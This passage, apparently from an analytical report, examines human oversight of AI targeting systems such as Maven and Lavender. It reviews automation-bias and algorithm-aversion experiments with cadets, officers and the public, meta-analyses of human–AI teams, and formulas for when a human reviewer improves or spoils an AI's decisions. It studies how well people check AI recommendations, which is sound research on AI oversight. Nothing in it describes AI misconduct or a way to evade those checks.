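The pace could rise further. The journalist Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). At 5,000 targets a day, the same 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have under three minutes per target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene.

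Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. The new version might have flagged the school if it could search the tool that held the analyst's note, but with access only to the official database, it would have found the same false entry.

### How the two failures differ

AI produced the false claim in the ship incident, whereas the one in Minab was an old classification that people had failed to correct. The speed and scale of the AI-assisted campaign may have kept anyone from noticing that error. Better chatbots could prevent errors like the first, but they would do little about the second without access to better data, because a system that never hallucinates can still repeat errors in its data.

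The ship also received individual attention that the school apparently did not. It was a single vessel from a nuclear-armed state, and boarding it required a special operation. The school was one of about 1,000 targets, and its label made it look like an ordinary military site. Strategic decisions are usually more like the boarding, since leaders tend to consider them one at a time. But a leader may base such a decision on facts from a system that processes thousands of items, as with the misidentified fuel trucks in the blockade scenario.

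People stopped the boarding, which is evidence for keeping them involved, even though other people had sent the report, believed it and put aircraft in the air. The officials who stopped it could trace the claim back to a chatbot's answer and see that it was wrong. But an equally careful reviewer of the Minab target could have read its whole entry in the official database and still concluded that it was a naval facility, because they would have had to look elsewhere to discover the school.

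## The aircraft-identification experiment with the public and West Point cadets

Incidents alone cannot show how often people follow a machine that is wrong, so Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military AI, designed an experiment to measure it. Participants judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, as the Vincennes crew had to, and may change their answer after receiving advice. In 2022 they tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported the results in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which a journal published in 2024. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers.

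### How a trial works

Participants first learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practise on five pictures with no time limit and find out after each one whether they were right.

Participants then make ten timed identifications. In each round, they have 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features obscured and answer "friendly" or "enemy". In the first five rounds, they can see enough to work out the right answer. The last five are harder, and in some, one of the three features is completely hidden.

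After giving a first answer, the participant reads a message with the opinion of a supposed team member. The message might state that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy and "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". The participant then confirms or changes their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the message came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control condition, participants read that their team could not reach them and had no chance to change their answers.

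The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so sources labeled as well tested and sources labeled as still in testing were both right about half the time. In the terms of the Petrov calculation, the advice had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate. Participants could not know this and had to rely on the label.

If participants cannot check the picture again, they should switch only when they believe the source is more accurate than they are. Let a be the chance that the participant's first answer is right, and b the chance that the advice is right. If their errors are independent, the advice is right and the participant wrong with probability b × (1 − a), while the reverse has probability a × (1 − b). Switching is the better choice when

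b × (1 − a) > a × (1 − b)

which simplifies to b > a. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, and the comparable members of the public got 52%. Faced with contradictory advice from a source they believed to be 70% accurate, a typical cadet should therefore keep their answer and a typical member of the public should switch. A group that switches less is not necessarily using advice better, since its members may simply have less need of it.

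### The curve relating AI knowledge to reliance

The nine countries were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, with about 1,000 participants in each. The samples represented all adults except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's "AI background" from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions about AI, how much the person had heard or read about it, and their experience of programming and of using AI applications.

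Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. The results roughly fit that pattern. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with intermediate scores and 16% for those with the highest. They call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

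The curve shows how often participants switched their answers, not how often they were wrong to switch. A participant who corrects a mistake raises the curve as much as one who abandons a right answer. The 20% at the bottom shows that beginners switched less than people who knew slightly more, but it doesn't show that they rejected good advice.

Another analysis in the same paper is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn took the participants who had done badly in practice and looked at the cases where AI advice led them to correct a mistake or make one. Among those with little AI background, about half of these changes were corrections, roughly what people would get by switching answers blindly. The share was nearly 70% among those with the most background.

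The upper end of the curve depends on relatively few people. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The lower end conflicts with other research. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found, using cross-country data and six further studies, that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it because they were more likely to see it as magical. That research studied consumers, who may welcome AI that seems magical in a product but hesitate to let it identify an enemy aircraft.

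The Dunning-Kruger label can also mislead, because people may overrate either their understanding of AI or their own skill at the task, and these two errors have different effects. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also relied on AI less when they had reason to feel competent. Those who got all five practice pictures wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

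### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues considered two opposing predictions. Officers might over-rely on AI because modern combat rewards speed and because they know their own limits. Military training and lessons about AI might instead make them more careful. West Point's theme for the academic year of the experiment was "The Human and the Machine."

The researchers recruited cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit. Of the 529 they contacted, 236 completed the experiment. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

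The main results come from the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate the problem because the totals include trials with correct advice, where this error was impossible. In a model limited to trials with wrong AI advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

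Even these rates include people who had no right answer to abandon, because their first answer was already wrong and the wrong advice merely confirmed it. If first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice, wrong advice persuaded cadets to abandon a right answer about 11% of the time (8.3 / 0.77) and the public about 35% of the time (18.2 / 0.52). This rough estimate suggests that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published rates imply.

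The two groups also responded differently to the labels, as these switching rates from Kahn and colleagues show:

| Source of the advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, but whether the source was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Neither distinction mattered much to the young members of the public. The paper's summary tables put overall switching about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

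It is good to ask how well a source has been tested, and an officer who had asked this about the report on the Chinese ship might have stopped the boarding earlier. But calibrated reliance depends on how often the advice is right, and the testing label in this experiment was unrelated to that. The cadets showed that they would use information about testing, but they had no chance to learn from experience which sources to trust.

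### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training and knowledge of AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets had an average AI background of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public. Kahn and colleagues say this puts cadets further along the curve towards good calibration.

Whether the cadets' results fit the curve from the nine-country study depends on which version of the curve one uses. In the study's simple averages, switching peaked at a background score of about 0.2, and the cadets are well past that. In the statistical model, which adjusts for age, education and other factors, the effect of a background score B is 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B². This is highest at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. The 2026 paper gives more weight to the quiz questions, but with the original weights the cadets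 would still average about 0.39. The model would therefore predict that a typical cadet switches more than almost anyone, but cadets switched about half as often as the public.

The cadet study's own model also showed no significant link between AI background and following wrong advice after controlling for each person's group. But the model tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curved one.

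Cadets were also about as reluctant to follow human analysts as they were to follow AI, switching their answers a little over half as often as the public in both cases. That suggests a general tendency to stand by their first answers, which lessons about AI would not obviously produce. The cause is unclear. The simplest explanation is that cadets were better at recognising the aircraft and so had less reason to change their minds, but in the model, practice scores did not significantly predict errors either.

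### Counting agreement as rejection

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to follow good advice. The trial counts show that many of these supposed rejections came from people who already agreed with the advice.

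The problem is how the researchers defined following advice. Participants counted as following the AI's advice only if they switched their answer to match it, and failing to follow correct advice counted as aversion. Suppose a cadet correctly answers "friendly", the algorithm also answers "friendly", and the cadet confirms. Because the cadet has not switched, this definition treats the agreement as a rejection.

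The number of trials indicates that the researchers included cases in which the AI's advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The 702 members of the public each completed five easier rounds, making 3,510 trials. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 trials should have included it, close to the 1,592 in the results. The same calculation for cadets gives 524, compared with 516 in the results. Keeping only the trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer would have left about half as many, because advice that is right half the time contradicts half of all first answers, however accurate the participants are.

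About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, would have had correct advice. The researchers counted aversion in 229 of them. For all 229 to be real rejections, at least 89% of the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong, but the cadets got 77% right during practice. If they were as accurate as they had been during practice, only about 59 of the 258 first answers were wrong, so at most 59 of the 229 cases could have been rejections. The other 170 or so were agreements. For the public, at most about 380 of the 718 cases could have been rejections.

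The flaw in this measure is clearest for a participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never switched. That person would have an automation-bias rate of 0% and an algorithm-aversion rate of about 50%, and so would appear more averse to algorithms than either group in the study.

The way the score is calculated also explains why the two groups had almost the same score. Half the advice was correct, and participants kept their first answer in about nine out of ten of those trials, which gives a score of 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Any group that rarely switches will score close to 45%, whether its members distrust AI or know the answer, so the similar scores are not evidence that cadets and the public were equally averse.

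Aversion could still be more common than bias. If 29 of the cadets' 258 trials with correct advice ended in a switch, and about 59 began with a wrong answer, cadets refused about half of the corrections offered. The same calculation gives about four-fifths for the public. Both rates are higher than the estimates of 11% and 35% for being misled, and they suggest that cadets were less averse than the public. But the cadets' rate is very sensitive to the assumptions, and would fall to about a quarter if 53% of the advice had been correct instead of 50%.

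Even participants who really refused the advice may not have shown algorithm aversion, if that means rejecting advice at least as reliable as the alternative. The advice was right half the time, and the cadets were right more often, at least in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. To measure aversion properly, researchers would need a source whose accuracy participants knew, and would count only the trials in which it correctly contradicted them.

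### From aircraft pictures to crises

The experiment most closely resembles the work of a junior operator who has seconds to identify an object. Horowitz and Kahn chose the task partly for that reason, arguing that members of the public can stand in for the relatively low-ranking personnel who would do such work. Participants had to predict what an aircraft was, but not decide how certain they should be before shooting at it. The two leaders with thresholds of 90% and 98% could do equally well in this test and still make opposite decisions about war.

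Participants also could not answer "I don't know", which would have been the most accurate response when a crucial feature was hidden. In a crisis, an adviser who admits uncertainty can give a leader reason to wait. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about obscure visual details in films. The AI was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the time, compared with 2% for those who could consult it. Experiments that force a choice between "friendly" and "enemy" cannot detect this effect.

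Participants in the aircraft experiment had nothing important at stake, and people may be more careful when they do. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by adding small rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones. With these incentives, people with access to AI consulted it less and gave more correct answers (16% instead of 11%), but they still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), the Wharton study of "cognitive surrender", similarly found that payments and feedback changed how well people performed but did not stop them from relying on faulty AI. Small payments cannot reproduce the pressure of a possible nuclear attack, which could make an officer check more carefully or accept whatever answer is available.

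The advice in the aircraft experiment was also much less persuasive than a chatbot's might be. The cadets saw only a short message with no reasons or evidence, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) described them as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot". The analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship received an answer that combined public information with secret intercepts. Cadets who can resist a one-line opinion about wing shapes might find it harder to resist an answer like that.

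The comparison between the groups has further weaknesses. The researchers matched the public to the cadets by age and university education, but the public came from nine countries and was 43% male, while the cadets were 72% male. The public also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little. The cadets were similarly reluctant to follow human analysts, so changing attitudes to AI are less likely to explain the gap, but a new public sample would test this better.

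The cadets were not randomly assigned to military training. West Point selects its students, and those who volunteered may have been more interested or more careful than those who didn't. A stronger study would randomly give some cadets the AI lessons before the test and others afterwards. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The results may not apply to serving personnel, since an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

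Each participant also worked alone. Kahn and colleagues note that a military could create the same danger by adopting procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A well-trained officer who followed those procedures would make the same mistake as someone with automation bias, and testing officers individually would not reveal the problem.

The experiment measures errors of commission but not errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software gave no warning. Participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, and in the control condition, where they received none, the trial ended without that chance. To measure omissions, researchers could ask participants to watch a stream of aircraft, have the software fail to flag a few enemies, and count how many of those the participants report on their own.

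## Experiments with Israeli and American military personnel

Participants in the aircraft experiment identified a plane but did not decide whether to attack it. Three studies from Israel, the United States and Australia examined decisions closer to that one, although no real lives were at stake. None found the general deference to AI that many critics of military AI expect.

### Approving a strike on a machine's information

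Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and published the results in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Some participants assessed intelligence about a target from the AI system, while others assessed intelligence from human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because AI has limits and it is unclear who is responsible for its mistakes.

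Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He does not say how large the difference was. He also reports no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming it so often that it could become conventional wisdom without evidence.

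However, participants can prefer human advice and still rely too much on both sources, so comparing the two cannot rule out automation bias. Suppose that only half of the strikes each source proposes deserve approval, and that participants approve 85% of those from human officers and 75% of those from the AI. At least a third of the AI strikes they approve would be mistakes, even though they trust the AI less than they trust people.

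According to a reader's summary of the paper on Schneier on Security, participants also approved more strikes if they were men, politically conservative or more vengeful towards the adversary. These traits have no obvious connection with the quality of the intelligence, which suggests that participants, like the two leaders in the earlier example, required different levels of certainty before approving a strike.

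### Why reluctance grows with civilian harm

The threshold rule predicts the larger gap at high collateral damage even if people's trust in AI stays constant, so the gap does not necessarily show that they trust AI less when more lives are at stake.

Suppose a strike would harm the same bystanders whether or not the target is genuine. Let C be that harm, and let V be the harm that the strike prevents if the target is genuine. Striking a false target then costs C, while holding fire against a genuine one costs V − C. Putting these into the earlier formula gives

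p* = C / (C + V − C) = C / V

Suppose a participant believes that human officers are right 90% of the time and the AI system 80% of the time. If V is 10 and C is 6, her threshold is 60%, and she approves the strike whichever source proposed it. If C rises to 8.5, her threshold is 85%, and she approves only the strike that the officers proposed, even though her opinion of the AI has not changed. If C is 12, she should refuse both, because the strike would do more harm than good even against a genuine target.

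Whether she was wrong to treat the two sources differently at 8.5 depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is right 80% of the time, her reliance is calibrated, but if it is right 90% of the time, as the officers are, she is showing algorithm aversion and giving up a strike that her own values favour.

### What explanations changed

The second Israeli experiment added details about the intelligence behind each strike. Participants saw three points of source data, according to the summary on Schneier on Security. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. The researchers are more cautious in the paper's abstract, writing that explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations.

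A smaller gap is an improvement only if people approve the right strikes. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. Without explanations, participants approve 56 of the sound strikes and four of the unsound ones. With explanations, they approve 80 strikes in total. If those are 75 sound strikes and five unsound ones, the explanations helped participants tell the two apart, but if they are 64 and 16, participants approved 80% of each kind. Approval rises from 60% to 80% in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the total whether explanations improved decisions or only made the system more persuasive.

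Explanations also take time to read. An extra 30 seconds for each of 1,000 targets would add more than eight hours of work. A reviewer can examine only the evidence that the system displays. Clive Robinson, a Schneier on Security commenter who said he used to be involved in such work, pointed out that an analyst who sees some of the inputs cannot tell whether others are missing. An explanation of the Minab target based on the official database would have supported the false label.

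### What American officers want from an AI system

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey on trust in AI among senior officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. The United States will choose its generals and admirals from this group. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions that differ in several features at once.

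Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military AI technology. Lushenko varied nine features at random:

- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or collecting intelligence
- its precision
- its autonomy
- the number of civilians it killed
- the number of soldiers it saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country used it

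One description might be of an unregulated, fully autonomous aerial strike system that killed 20 civilians. The next might be of a ground system, partly controlled by people, that collected intelligence under international rules.

The officers rated each system on a five-point scale from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. Because the features varied independently, comparing all the fully autonomous systems with all those under shared control, for example, should roughly cancel out the effects of the other features. The remaining difference in average trust is the effect of autonomy.

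| Change in the AI system | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| From 0–2 civilian deaths to the highest number | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

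Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, lowering trust by more than one step on the five-point scale. Neither the type of platform nor which other countries used the technology made a meaningful difference, although some officers worried that China might have developed countermeasures to a system it also used. Officers trusted systems under shared control more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones, so more human control did not always increase their trust. Their answers were fairly stable, with 87% of ratings matching when Lushenko showed the same description twice.

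Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the ratings seem to measure more than that. An officer may refuse to use a system even if it predictably kills 1,000 civilians every time. One officer wrote that they would accept civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers". Better evidence of the system's accuracy would not change that judgment about which losses are acceptable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is much closer to algorithm aversion.

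Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers have demanding standards when they think about AI in general. But the survey did not test whether officers would apply those standards to a convincing recommendation, because they rated descriptions and received no advice to accept or reject.

### Whether strategic uses are different

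Despite the title of his paper, Lushenko did not compare strategic uses of AI with tactical ones. He asked every officer to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary", and the features they considered mostly concern weapons and other battlefield equipment. No officer read about software that advises a president on whether to start a war or negotiate. Lushenko's *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, appears to describe the same survey and says it tested service members' willingness to work with AI on the battlefield.

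He argues that the results probably apply at every level, because senior officers are responsible for connecting battlefield operations to strategic aims. He also cites earlier research finding that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. To address doubts that the results carry over, he suggests repeating the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

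The difficulty of testing strategic software is a reason to expect officers to trust it differently from tactical software. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system if there was no human to hold accountable. Engineers can test whether software recognises tanks that accurately, but there are too few past crises to test how accurately it estimates whether a rival intends to attack. Officers who base their trust on precision would therefore have little evidence to rely on in strategic decisions.

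### When people can see for themselves

The Australian study involved a much simpler kind of advice. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. They made some decisions with the help of Athena AI, a commercial vision AI system that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen, and others without it.

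The labels had no significant effect on participants' choices, at least in simple situations where they were confident in what they saw. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some ethical concerns about vision AI are premature, and that some of the hope that it will make soldiers' choices more ethical may be unfounded.

The Australian result is less surprising if participants could already see what the software was labelling, because a box marked "person" adds almost nothing when the person is in plain view. The Israeli participants had to rely on intelligence from someone or something else, as leaders in a crisis usually do. The head of state in the blockade scenario cannot check for herself whether the vehicles on the coast are fuel trucks or missile launchers, so the Australian result gives little reason to think that a mistaken label would leave her decision unchanged.

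### When reluctance is an error and when it is restraint

The purpose of involving people may be precisely that they are reluctant to approve a strike. The University of Haifa's *New Military Technologies* summarises an article in which Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue for meaningful human control of autonomous weapons even if machines comply with the law better than people do. They believe that the power to withhold lethal force, for reasons of dignity and discretion, is central to regulating war and that automation cannot replicate it.

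The gap in the Israeli experiments is a poor measure of this kind of restraint. A participant who refuses a strike because it would kill too many civilians, whoever proposed it, shows restraint but does not widen the gap. Only someone who would approve the strike on a human officer's information but refuse it on the AI's widens it. That person may be misjudging how accurate each source is, but may also have a sound reason, such as being able to question the officer and hold them responsible.

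Distrust of AI can have good results by accident. If participants are too willing to approve harmful strikes on human advice, distrust of AI will prevent some harmful strikes even when the AI is as accurate as the officers. The distrust would still be mistaken, and it would prevent good strikes too.

To separate error from restraint, researchers would need to know whether each target was genuine and whether the civilian harm was acceptable. They can decide which targets are genuine when they write the scenario. People disagree about how much harm is acceptable, which is harder to resolve, but a panel of military lawyers could rule on each strike beforehand, or the participants could receive rules of engagement with a fixed limit on civilian deaths. The researchers could then count how many sound and unsound strikes people approved from each source. Researchers cannot score Lushenko's survey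 this way, because there is no correct level of trust in an imaginary system.

A good experiment would also include cases in which the AI recommends holding fire. An officer who rejects an AI's proposed strike may be showing restraint or may simply distrust the AI. But if the AI identifies a supposed missile launch as a sensor fault, an officer who dismisses that assessment because it came from software makes war more likely. If people distrust AI equally in both cases, their aversion does not protect against escalation.

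### Whether reluctance would survive in combat

Reports from Gaza seem to conflict with the Israeli experiments. Another reader on Schneier on Security quoted a passage in which the researchers mention reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Operators reportedly often spent 20 seconds on each target, and at that rate one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At five minutes each, it would take more than 3,000 hours.

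Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The Israeli military has responded to such criticism by saying that highly trained people make its targeting decisions (The Jerusalem Post, *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*). Both could be right, because a trained officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

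The experiments and the reports may also both be accurate. Participants could be less willing to approve strikes proposed by AI than those proposed by humans, yet still approve most of both. The reader who quoted the passage wondered whether people had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. In combat, an operator whose commander expects results may have a long list of AI-proposed targets and no human-proposed ones to choose instead.

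Orders can make an operator's doubts irrelevant. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, writes that Israeli officers had permission to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative that Lavender flagged. Under such a rule, the operator only has to confirm that the strike is within the limit. In an earlier article, Lushenko (2023) warned that American officers may similarly approve military AI they distrust, which he considers a serious problem. An officer who expresses strong distrust in a survey could still approve the system's recommendation.

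Experience could change people's attitudes in either direction. Lushenko cites research showing that users' initially high trust in AI declines as they see it make errors. But an operator who approves hundreds of strikes and rarely learns which ones hit the wrong people may see few errors. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. Researchers could study some of these pressures by giving randomly chosen participants a long queue of targets, a short time limit or an order to approve the system's proposals unless they can show a fault.

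Even if officers remained reluctant to approve AI proposals, the number of proposals could still lead to more strikes. The laws of war permit armies to attack enemy forces but do not require them to attack every lawful target. Shereshevsky worries that AI will lead armies to show less restraint, because they have often held back partly for lack of capacity. He imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. If officers approved 90% of the human proposals and only 60% of the AI's, annual strikes would still rise from 90 to 10,950.

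Shereshevsky and Shany therefore consider limits that do not depend on an operator's reluctance. The law could presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

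## When a human reviewer improves a decision and when the reviewer makes it worse

The military experiments show how people respond to AI advice, but not whether they make better decisions with it than the AI would make alone. Researchers in medicine, law and other civilian fields have often made that comparison. On average, a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

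### Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. If results follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of results for the better performer alone.

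| Human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, where the human was better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

The last two rows show that the result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers tested detection of fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

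Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but not as well as the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 comparisons tested the AI alone, and because the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

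Teams in the 2026 analysis did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In a crisis, software might check a heat signature while a foreign minister judges the rival's intentions. The finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Nobody has the records to tell whether leaders or software are better at estimating a rival's intentions, so the average in either of the last two rows of the table could apply to a leader in a crisis. The warning in the last row is much more relevant to recognising objects in images, where testers can measure the accuracy of both people and software.

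### The condition for a yes-or-no decision

A simple formula shows why a competent reviewer can make good advice worse. Suppose an AI recommends one of two answers and is right with probability a. The reviewer accepts its correct recommendations at rate r and catches its wrong ones at rate c. Because there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong one produces the right one. The pair is therefore right with probability

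a × r + (1 − a) × c

The reviewer improves on the AI only if this is greater than a, which simplifies to

(1 − a) × c > a × (1 − r)

A reviewer improves decisions overall if they correct more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce by overruling its correct advice. Suppose an AI makes 2,000 decisions and is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer accepts 95% of its correct advice. The AI gets 1,900 decisions right, and the reviewer wrongly overrules 95 of them, so the reviewer has to catch more than 95 of the AI's 100 mistakes to improve the results. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the same reviewer would wrongly overrule 99 correct decisions and make the results worse even by catching all 20 mistakes.

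The reviewer may still be worth keeping in case the AI becomes less reliable. If this reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, the pair is right 93.25% of the time, slightly worse than the AI alone. If an adversary's decoys cut the AI's accuracy to 70% without also fooling the reviewer, the pair would be right 84.5% of the time, 14.5 percentage points better than the AI alone. The reviewer would improve overall accuracy if the AI were in this degraded state for more than about 11% of decisions.

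### How often reviewers rescue and spoil decisions

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements for the formula, drawn from more than 41,000 judgments in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their first answer in only 34% of cases, and when their first answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

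In every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted people about 21 times, and they rejected its advice in about 14 of these. It wrongly contradicted them about 13 times, and they rejected its advice in about 10. People advised by the AI were therefore right in roughly 74 cases, compared with 77 for the AI alone and 69 for people alone. These totals are approximate because they combine averages from different datasets. In the formula, r was about 82% and c about 45%. Reviewers caught so few of the AI's 23 mistakes partly because they had made about ten of them themselves.

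Rieger and other researchers on automation call this "badbettering", from a German word for making something worse by trying to improve it. Their In-Mind article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute to it. They also underestimate how accurate AI is, even after seeing the statistics. A leader who has promised that humans will decide could feel this need very strongly.

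Reviewers did much better in a trial of court work. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted supporting lines from the case file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but those differences were small and not statistically significant.

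The trial also shows that formal approval can miss serious defects. In a sample of 92 real requests for judgment, six had defects serious enough to require rejection, but the court had not rejected any of the 92 on the grounds that the researchers checked. Court staff spend about four minutes on each case, while the students had up to ten minutes and a checklist.

### Why a veto can be worth having even if it lowers accuracy

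Accuracy treats a mistaken attack and a missed one as equally bad, which a leader may not. Suppose a reviewer can veto an attack that the AI recommends but cannot order one that it advises against. Let a now be the share of the AI's attack recommendations that are right. Using the losses from the earlier threshold formula, the veto reduces the expected loss if

(1 − a) × c × L_false > a × (1 − r) × L_miss

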